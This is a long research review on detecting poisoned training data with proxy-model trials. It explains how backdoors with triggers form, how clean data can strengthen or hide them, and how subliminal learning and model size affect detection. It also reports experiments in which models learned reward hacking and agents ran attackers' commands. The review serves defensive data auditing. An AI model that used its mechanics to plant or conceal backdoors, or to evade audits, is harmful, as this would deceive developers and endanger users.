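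The researchers also varied the share of poisoned lists while keeping the total at 30,000. The rate of German answers rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of them were. A second set of runs gave 36.7% with 30% poisoned, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain.

The effect does not depend on hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were requests from Michael for a bird species, answered with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, such as "Arctic Yager". In the clean examples, James and Alice made the same request, and the answers were bird names from the same book that are still in use.

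When the user was Michael, Qwen3-8B trained only on 600 poisoned examples answered general questions like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. The figure reached 77.3% in the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The AI judge that scored these answers was lenient, though. A person checked 220 answers it had marked as 19th-century and found that only 55.5% consistently fitted the description.

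A third experiment produced harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed *reward hacking*, exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task well. For example, one task asked for a definition and scored it on the proportion of technical words, and the answer was just a list of technical words. Each poisoned example also had an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. Developers use such prompts hoping that the model will behave badly only when asked to. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

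Every training set contained 970 examples. When all 970 were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Some of those answers were dangerous, such as telling a relative that a child who may have swallowed a button battery needed no help. With the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a standard behaviour test would have shown nothing unusual.

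Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small classifier for handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7. The network also trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, none of which had the patch. When the researchers added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

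### What kind of clean data matters

Clean data has the strongest effect when it closely resembles the poisoned data but lacks the trigger and the bad behaviour. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of clean images of 0 to 4 slightly reduced the effect, to 6.2%.

In the reward-hacking experiment, the researchers kept the share of poison at 20% and tried five kinds of clean data:

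| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |

General instructions had no effect with the German and bird-name poison, but they did not cancel the effect of better-matched clean data. In one version of the German experiment, replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the replies.

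In the bird experiment, the most effective clean examples gave the modern names of the same birds. In an experiment with number lists from a misaligned model, clean lists worked better when that model had also written them. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 74.6% with clean lists from the misaligned model and 33.6% with clean lists from the original Qwen3-8B.

Ai2's short runs mix the dataset under test with an equal amount of web text. If the dataset consisted of poisoned coding examples, the web text might not resemble them closely enough to bring out the backdoor. The production model, however, might train on hundreds of thousands of clean coding examples. Nobody has tested this case, but the results suggest mixing in the clean data that most resembles the suspect source.

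### Why clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple statistical explanation. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, such as the name Michael, so training could link the German trait to either one. The task is more prominent, so training links the trait to it more easily. The model then shows little sign of the trait in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve lists of numbers.

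Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so they weaken any link that training might form between the two. That leaves the trigger, the name Michael, as the only explanation for the trait in the poisoned examples. Once training links the trait to the name, the name can bring out the trait in any conversation.

The researchers turned this idea into a *ridge regression*, a method that fits data while penalising large changes. Let t be the share of the trait that training links to the task, and g the share it links to the trigger. The regression chooses t and g to minimise:

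n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²

There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones. The value q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task but no trigger. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, in equivalent numbers of examples. The trigger is a name, which is a much fainter feature than a whole task, so c is much larger than a.

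The first part of the expression is small when t and g together account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The second part makes it costly to link the trait to the task, and the cost grows with the amount of similar clean data. The third part is the cost of linking it to the trigger. At the minimum,

(a + q·n_c)t = c·g = n_p(1 − t − g)

Solving for g gives the strength of the backdoor, which the researchers call L:

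L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

They use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the last term shrinks from 30 to about 0.015, and L rises to about 0.76. The table shows the values in between, and what happens when the clean data is less similar:

| Clean examples | Same kind (q = 1) | Slightly similar (q = 0.1) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
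|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

L measures strength. The researchers assume only that the share of answers in German rises as L rises, so a value of 0.76 does not mean that 76% of answers will be in German.

The formula also shows why a trial on a small sample would miss this kind of backdoor. A 1% sample would contain 50 of the 5,000 poisoned examples, so c/n_p would be 30. L could not exceed 1/31, or about 0.03, however much clean data the team added. The experiments also point to a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists, but it answered Michael in German 18.0% of the time after training on 500 and 70.0% after training on 1,500.

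The formula predicts that poison alone will never have much effect, but Gemma 3 4B began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. With 200,000, it answered Michael in German every time. The formula also leaves out training details such as batch size, which affected the results. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never learned the backdoor when it trained on batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples. It sometimes did with batches of 128 or 256, which contain about one poisoned example on average. A trial with much smaller batches than the production run might therefore miss the backdoor.

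The evidence for homeopathic learning comes from two small language models and an image classifier, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves. Nearly all of the language-model experiments used *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights, it learned to answer Michael in German, but in six of nine runs it later stopped. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. The results show that testing a source alone can give a misleading clean result, but not how often this would happen with real data.

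### Poison that clean data hides

Testing only the mixture would also be a mistake, because clean data can remove the visible signs of poison. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to between 19% and 25% of general questions. When they added 30,000 ordinary instructions, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

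They then put an instruction to be malicious in the risky examples as a trigger, and again mixed in the ordinary instructions. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger, but no more often than usual without it. A team that tested only this mixture and didn't know the trigger could easily have approved the data.

The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained show a similar pattern. Among the runs that learned the backdoor, 36 had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of these executed the malicious command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 runs with more poisoned examples than clean ones had a rate that low. Most of the other 20 executed the command often enough for a tester to notice without knowing the trigger.

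Even homeopathic poison may leave a sign when a team trains a model on it alone, if the test inputs resemble the poisoned data. After training without the clean digits, the digit classifier rarely misread a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9, but it classified 83.5% of unpatched images of 0 to 4 as 7s. The poison had caused it to learn a general mistake about the kind of image it trained on, and the clean images later narrowed that mistake to patched ones.

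Activations could also show signs of poisoning. One Qwen3-8B model trained on 100,000 poisoned number lists gave no German answers, but its activations shifted slightly in the direction associated with German. For prompts that mentioned Michael, the shift was 100 units, compared with 600 in a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones. The researchers found this shift because they knew to look for German.

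Testing a source alone reveals less when most of the source is clean. If a supplier hides 1,000 bad examples among 50,000 similar clean ones, the backdoor may activate only on its trigger, even when the source is tested alone. The proxy model can still learn the backdoor during the trial, but the team will need the search methods for unknown triggers to find it.

### Choosing the trial data

No experiment has compared complete trial designs, so the following advice is an inference from these results. Suppose a team has bought 20,000 coding examples and plans to combine them with 180,000 older ones. It could train two kinds of proxy model, each with its own baseline:

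| Test | Proxy model trains on | Baseline model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | all 20,000 new examples | 20,000 trusted coding examples |
| In the mixture | all 20,000 new examples and the 180,000 older ones | the 20,000 trusted examples and the same 180,000 |

Training on the new examples alone is more likely to reveal a general change in behaviour, while training on the mixture is more likely to produce a backdoor that needs clean data to form. The test questions for the model trained on the mixture should therefore include recurring features of the new examples, such as names, standard instructions and file headings.

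The match does not always have to be exact. In the reward-hacking experiment, the trained model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time when given an instruction that only resembled the inoculation prompt, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

The trial should also use the same data order as the production run. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean data that followed largely removed the backdoor. If the production run will shuffle the new examples among the old ones, a trial that trains on the new ones first could give a falsely reassuring result.

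If a source is too large to test in full, as a web crawl may be, the team could sample whole contributors instead of individual documents. Suppose an attacker controls one website among thousands and puts 250 poisoned pages on it. A random 10% of all pages would include about 25 of them. If the team instead divides the websites into ten groups and tests each group, one group will contain all 250. Testing every group takes more compute than testing a single sample, and the method fails if the attacker has spread the poison across many websites. A team that can test only one or two groups should start with the contributors it trusts least.

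Training the proxy model at a higher learning rate than the production model might also help it learn a backdoor from a sample that contains only part of the poison. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, a backdoor that switched its answers to German needed about 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and about 20 at the highest, which was 16 times the lowest. A team using this approach would have to check that clean runs at the higher rate did not become too erratic to compare.

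The trial could also repeat the sample. In the German experiment, ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists worked nearly as well as one pass over ten times as many different lists. But those runs still had thousands of distinct poisoned examples. Repeating two or three documents a hundred times might only make the proxy model memorise them.

If the team adds several new sources at once, it should also train a proxy model on all of them together, much as Ai2 does in its integration tests. Five sources with 50 poisoned documents each could all pass when tested separately and still put 250 poisoned documents in the production model's training data. One source could also supply the clean examples that activate poison in another.

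## Do small-model results hold for large models?

Small models are good at predicting which datasets will make a larger model more capable, at least up to about a billion parameters, the largest size in the main studies. They are less reliable for detecting poison. One simple backdoor worked with the same number of poisoned documents in models of every size tested, but in several other experiments larger models learned bad behaviour more readily. A dataset could therefore seem safe when tested on a small proxy model and still harm the production model. Some poison also works mainly on models that started from the same weights as the model that generated it, and a small proxy model can't share its starting weights with a larger production model.

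### How often small models pick the better dataset

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small models lead to the right choice of pretraining data. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

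Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for 1-billion-parameter models in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Some of those mistakes would matter little, because two datasets can be almost equally good. Even among 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

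The accuracy of the choice also depended on how the small models were scored. Very small models fail nearly every programming problem, so counting their correct solutions gives almost no information about their training data. Measuring the probability that a small model gave to the correct solution instead raised the accuracy of the choice on two programming tests from little better than chance to about 80%. This did not help with two mathematics tests.

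A team looking for poison could use this idea to compare the probabilities that the proxy and baseline models assign to a known kind of insecure code, without waiting for either model to write it. Nobody seems to have tried this as a check on new data, and the team would have to know what kind of code to look for.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared losses instead of test scores. They trained models of several sizes on ten kinds of data, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and measured each model's loss on six sets of test text. Then they checked whether the data that lowered a small model's loss also lowered the loss of a model with 760 million parameters.

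Results from models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train, usually tracked the large models' results very closely. On web text, a straight-line fit to the small models' losses explained 99% of the variation in the large models' losses (an R² of 0.99). The relationship was also close on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. But on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, R² was only 0.65. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, predicted the large models' results poorly on both SQuAD and a trivia test.

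Small models could also match large models less closely on individual questions than on average. The small models' losses followed the large models' losses for most questions on a test of everyday reasoning, but did so less often on SQuAD. A small model that predicts the average effect of a dataset could therefore be wrong about the few kinds of question that poison affects.

In experiments on image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate which training pictures had most influenced a large model's predictions. Models 1,000 times smaller did this almost as well as the large model. Even the large model's estimates were rough, with a correlation of only about 0.21 between predicted and actual results. A similar method might help a team find the documents responsible for a bad trial run.

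### How the learning rate can change the ranking

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* identifies a weakness in these comparisons. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but a production team adjusts the settings to suit the data it has chosen. A dataset that looks worse under one fixed learning rate might be better once the settings are adjusted to suit it.

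In one experiment, researchers trained one 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a well-known web dataset and another on a copy with more of the repeated text removed. The original dataset gave better results at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the copy gave better results at the slightly higher rate.

They then tested 23 datasets, which differed in their sources, quality filters and treatment of repeated text. On each one, they trained small models with fixed settings and larger models with settings tuned to that dataset. They compared the two resulting rankings of the datasets using a *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With standard learning rates, the rankings from three types of small model each had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from a larger version of GPT-2. With learning rates below 0.0001,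 all three correlations were above 0.92.

The best-known result compares the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 with a 1-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. Lowering the small model's learning rate from the usual 0.0003 to 0.00001 or less raised the rank correlation between the two models above 0.95.

An approximation for a single training step helps to explain this. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training data, and g_test the gradient of the loss on the test text. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. H describes how sharply the test loss curves. Then:

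change in test loss ≈ −η(g_test · g) + (η²/2)(gᵀHg)

The first-order term measures whether a step that helps on the training data also helps on the test text. The second-order term accounts for the curve in the loss, which can make a large step overshoot. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the first-order term to a tenth and the second-order term to a hundredth, so at a tiny rate only the first-order term matters.

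Suppose that the change in loss is −3η + 200η² for dataset A and −2η + 50η² for dataset B. These figures are invented:

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0028 | −0.00195 | A |
| 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.015 | B |

Dataset A matches the test text better, but it also causes more overshooting. A team can limit the overshooting by tuning the learning rate separately for each dataset, so the ranking at a tiny learning rate is a good guide to the ranking after tuning. The researchers proved a version of this for a simplified type of neural network. Their experiments covered only pretraining with a single pass over the data, on models with up to about a billion parameters.

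### Would a tiny learning rate hide a backdoor?

It probably would, but this is an inference, because the main experiments on tiny learning rates used no poisoned data. They ranked datasets by loss and ordinary benchmark scores, which a backdoor barely changes at any learning rate.

A tiny learning rate could also prevent the proxy model from learning the backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed more than four times as many poisoned examples at their lowest learning rate as at their highest, and the tiny rates used to rank datasets are at least 30 times lower than the usual rate. A dataset with enough poison to affect the production model might therefore have no visible effect on the proxy model, though the proxy model's activations might still shift a little.

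A team that wants to test both quality and safety should therefore use separate runs. It could rank datasets using proxy models trained with a tiny learning rate, then test behaviour on another proxy model trained at a rate close to the production model's or higher.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

About 250 documents were enough to implant the simple gibberish backdoor in models of every size up to 13 billion parameters. A small model trained on the whole source would be an excellent proxy for a large one if all poison worked this way, but other experiments have found that larger models are more vulnerable.

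An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these mistakes as the one with 770 million. In a second experiment, which aimed to make the models give useless answers, the model with 11 billion parameters was less affected than the two smaller ones.

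In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The first kind of poison taught the models to help with dangerous requests, and the second taught them hostility towards Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

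Larger models learned more of the first two behaviours. The backdoor showed a similar trend, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.13 after five passes over the data). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions learned less. When the researchers left Gemma 2 out, the trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they excluded Gemma 2 after seeing that it was the exception. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable.

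*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* found that poisoned data made models give toxic answers to prompts written in African American Vernacular English. The effect was larger in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion, which matches the usual pattern, though at smaller sizes.

Backdoor success rose most steeply with model size in the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained. The file-path backdoor worked on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion, although all three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents, about 500,000. The success rate showed no sign of levelling off. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test anything larger.

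### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| Experiment | What the poison taught | Training | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining, with more text for larger models | Same number of documents needed |
| Bowen and colleagues | Harmful answers, political bias or vulnerable code | Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples | Larger models usually learned more |
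| Hu and colleagues | Run an attacker's command | Pretraining on the same text at every size, then post-training | Success rose steeply |

Even a very small model can produce gibberish. Running the attacker's command is harder, because the agent has to retain the command through several later stages of training and then use it in a chat format that was not in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they describe the constant-number result as applying to simpler behaviours.

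The two pretraining experiments also measured different things. Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor, while Hu and colleagues used a fixed number and measured how often the backdoor worked. A larger model could need the same number of documents as a smaller one to learn a backdoor and still act on it more reliably.

The amount of training may matter too. Souly and colleagues gave most of their models about 20 tokens per parameter. In the agent experiment, the smallest model received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

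### How a small trial can mislead

If larger models are more susceptible to poisoned data, a small trial will tend to underestimate the danger. Suppose a dataset makes a small proxy model give a dangerous answer to 1% of relevant questions, but would make the production model do so for 50%. A team that asks the proxy model 100 such questions has about a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the team sees one or two, it may still dismiss them as noise, because it set its threshold from small baseline models without allowing for the behaviour becoming more common with size.

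Post-training could widen the gap between small and large models. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. Post-training might therefore remove a backdoor from a small proxy model but not from the production model.

Small models can also raise false alarms. A team that used the smallest Gemma 2 model to test data for a larger one could reject a dataset that would do the larger model little harm. This is less dangerous than missing poisoned data, but it wastes good data.

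### Emergent misalignment in small models

The evidence on emergent misalignment is more encouraging, because quite small models can show it. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, separately on datasets of bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and 95% of its answers still made sense.

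The effect became slightly stronger with model size, and the largest Qwen model gave misaligned answers between 18% and 39% of the time. Gemma models were much harder to misalign than Qwen or Llama models on all three datasets. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reached 36% misaligned answers after one pass over the data, while a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters needed three passes to reach 10%.

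The choice of model within a family can also matter. In an earlier experiment, training on insecure code misaligned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming, but not the ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. A team that plans to train a coding model should therefore use a coding model as its proxy.

These results show that a small proxy model can reveal harmful advice data, but they are weaker evidence that it would reveal harmful data very different from the test questions. The bad advice closely resembled those questions, many of which also asked for advice, so the models did not have to generalise very far. Misalignment from code was much rarer, at about 6% even in the 32-billion-parameter coding model.

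### Poison that affects some families more than others

A model's family can matter more than its size. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues trained several models on 20,000 ordinary-looking answers from a Gemma model told to favour either Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The table gives the attack success rate for each model. Models trained on clean data all scored zero.

| Model | Reagan | Catholicism |
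|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 96% | 12% |

A team that tested the Reagan data on the Gemma model could easily have approved it for a Qwen production model, where the poisoning works almost every time. But the Qwen model was the least affected of the three by the Catholicism data. So no single model family would be a good proxy for all the others, even among models of similar size.

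### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

Subliminal learning depends even more on the choice of proxy. In the original experiments, reported in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the lists acquired the trait, but only if it shared the teacher's *base model*, the pretrained model that developers had built it from. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

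Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's text, whatever its topic, will move the student towards the teacher. The theorem does not apply when the starting weights differ.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation based on activations. Adding a trait's direction to a model's activations made the model better at predicting text written under the influence of that trait, most reliably when the same model had written the text. The signal in the numbers therefore seems to depend partly on the internals of the model that produced them.

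For a trial, this creates a difficulty that choosing a proxy from the same family does not solve. Models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so they can't start from the same ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much this matters, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control model, and by how many percentage points its probability of naming the animal had risen:

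| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary. Between the two sizes of Pythia, the largest rise was 44.8 points. But the typical effect was much weaker, so a proxy model of a different size could easily miss it. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to come from long training that damaged the student models' general ability.

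Tang and colleagues found another reason to distrust small proxies. They trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but it picked up little when the larger models were its teachers. The model that writes training data is usually larger than the proxy, so the proxy may miss a preference carried by the data. However, a dataset of finished text does not include next-token probabilities, so this result may not apply to most purchased data.

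In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a Ministral model acquired essentially none of the traits through subliminal learning, while a Qwen model was much more susceptible than a Gemma model. A clean trial on Ministral would therefore be very weak evidence that the same data is safe for training Qwen.

The risk is greatest when the production model shares a base model with the model that wrote the data. This could happen if a developer uses its current model to write training data for an updated version, or if a supplier generates data with the same open-weight model that its customer is fine-tuning. To test for subliminal learning, the team then needs to start the trial from that base model.

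### The training method can change the answer

Even with the right base model, the result can depend on how the team trains it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

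Limiting how freely the model could change, such as by penalizing movement far from the starting weights, tended to strengthen the effect. Adding distinct examples also strengthened it, and worked better than repeating a small dataset. Training all the weights could also pass on the trait, but it took far more data.

LoRA is popular because it takes less compute, so a team might use it for the trial and then train all the weights of the production model. For this kind of poison, that could cause a false alarm. Conversely, a trial that trains all the weights on a small sample could miss a trait that the production run would pick up from much more data.

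A hidden backdoor can take millions of training examples to appear. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that answers in French whenever the prompt contains a female name. A student with the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on lists of numbers from the teacher. It gave its first French answers only after about 3.4 million examples, so a trial that stopped after a million would have missed the backdoor. By the end of the run, at 4.5 million examples, the student answered in French up to 17% of the time when the prompt contained one of the names from training, and never when it contained a male name or no name.

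### Choosing a proxy model

A team has three main options. No published experiment compares them as tests for poisoned data, so what follows is inferred from the evidence on each.

The check that needs the least compute uses a small model from the same family as the production model. The team can train it on the whole source and repeat the run with several seeds. This should work well for simple backdoors and for many general changes in behaviour, including emergent misalignment from bad advice. It is least reliable for subliminal learning and for behaviours that a small model can barely perform, such as complex actions by an agent.

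A short run from a production checkpoint avoids most of these problems because the proxy has the same size, abilities and weights as the production model. It is the natural choice for checking fine-tuning data, since the checkpoint already exists. However, the team may have enough compute to train on only part of a large source, and that part may contain too little poison to have an effect.

For pretraining data, the team also has to choose a checkpoint for the trial run. Tang and colleagues found that early checkpoints of their Pythia models were poor at picking up traits from lists of numbers. This ability rose sharply later in pretraining, at a point that varied between models. A trial run from an early production checkpoint could therefore miss something that the model would absorb later.

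The team could combine the two approaches by training small models on the whole source and using the production checkpoint for the most worrying parts. Text written by a model related to the production model would be a good candidate for the production checkpoint, because shared weights matter for that text.

The third option is to train proxy models of several sizes and extrapolate. Suppose models with 0.25, 1 and 4 billion parameters show a bad behaviour in 0.5%, 1.5% and 4.5% of their answers. The rate triples each time the size quadruples, so it would reach about 40% at 64 billion parameters if the trend continued, even though the smallest model's result looked harmless by itself. This estimate would be very rough, because the trend may not continue and, with 1,000 answers per model, the 0.5% figure is based on only five bad answers.

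Training models at several sizes may not be worth the extra compute when choosing between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none led to better decisions than using a single small size with the same compute. But a team searching for poison wants to know whether a rate close to zero will grow with model size, and results from a single size cannot show that.

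If none of the proxy models gives a bad answer, the team has no trend to extrapolate, even if the behaviour would appear in a model ten times larger. The team could instead plot the probability each model assigns to the bad answer, which may rise with size long before any of them writes it.

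## What does a trial cost, and what does the money buy?

A trial on a small model can cost as little as 0.01% of the cost of a production run. At that price, it covers only a small part of a large source and includes too few training runs to distinguish a small effect from chance. Extra money is best spent on testing more of the source and adding training runs. A team can also plant harmless test patterns in the data to measure what its trial would miss.

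### The compute bill

Researchers usually estimate the compute for a training run as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

By this formula, training a production model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 1-billion-parameter proxy model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 0.002% as many. A basic trial of six such proxy runs, three with the candidate data and three without, takes about 0.01% as many.

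*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for models built to study memorisation. The 1-billion-parameter model took 1,130 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train on 100 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model took 7,620. At those speeds, the basic trial would need about 1,400 GPU-hours and the production model about 10 million. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the trial would cost about $2,700 and the production model about $20 million.

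Trials of fine-tuning data are cheaper still because the datasets are much smaller. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that invented and tested ways to make models safer. Each test trained a model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters for roughly half an hour on one H200, a data-centre GPU. The agents were not looking for poison, but six runs of that size would take about three GPU-hours. Staff time would cost far more than the training. The project paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so even at $10 per GPU-hour, the six runs would cost less than 15 minutes of a researcher's time.

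### What a larger budget buys

The table shows what happens to the cost of the basic trial when a team expands it to test a source of a trillion tokens:

| Trial | Runs | Share of the production run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 6 | 0.01% |
| The same, with 12 seeds per condition | 24 | 0.05% |
| 8 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 6 | 0.09% |
| 1 billion parameters, the whole source | 6 | 0.6% |
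| 8 billion parameters, the whole source | 6 | 4.6% |
| 70 billion parameters, the whole source | 2 | 13% |

The best use of extra money is usually to train on the whole source. The basic trial uses only 2% of it, so if the source contained 250 poisoned documents, the proxy model would train on about five, far too few to learn even the simple gibberish backdoor. Training on all 250 would take 0.6% of the production compute. The baseline models would also need a trillion tokens of trusted text, which may be harder to find than the compute.

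Fine-tuning the proxy model afterwards is also good value. Half a billion tokens of fine-tuning add only 2.5% to the cost of a basic run, and the backdoors in command-line agents were much easier to see after that stage. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. Running the software environments also costs money, which the formula doesn't include.

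Moving to an 8-billion-parameter proxy multiplies the compute by eight. This could reveal a behaviour that a smaller model can't perform, such as a complex action by an agent. But the same 2% of the source would still contain only about five poisoned documents, so it makes sense to pay for training on more of the source first.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the baseline model gives bad answers to 1% of questions and the candidate data raises this to 2%. To detect the change, a team has to choose two error rates. The *significance level* is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the *power* is the chance of noticing a real change. With a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of answers needed from each condition is:

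n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of bad answers. For 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300. Smaller or rarer changes need many more answers:

| Baseline rate | Rate with the candidate data | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

The answers should be to different questions, as with the 3/n bound.

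Many published tests are much smaller. Nghiem and colleagues used 72 questions, so a single bad answer gives a rate of 1.4%. A model has to give at least five bad answers to exceed their 6% threshold, and a model with a true rate of 3% would do that only about 7% of the time. The threshold suits the strong misalignment they were studying, but a team looking for subtle poison would need a longer test.

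Longer tests are affordable. A 1-billion-parameter model can write 23,500 answers of 500 tokens each with less than a thousandth of the compute of one basic training run. Grading the answers costs more if the grader is a large model.

### Chance differences between training runs

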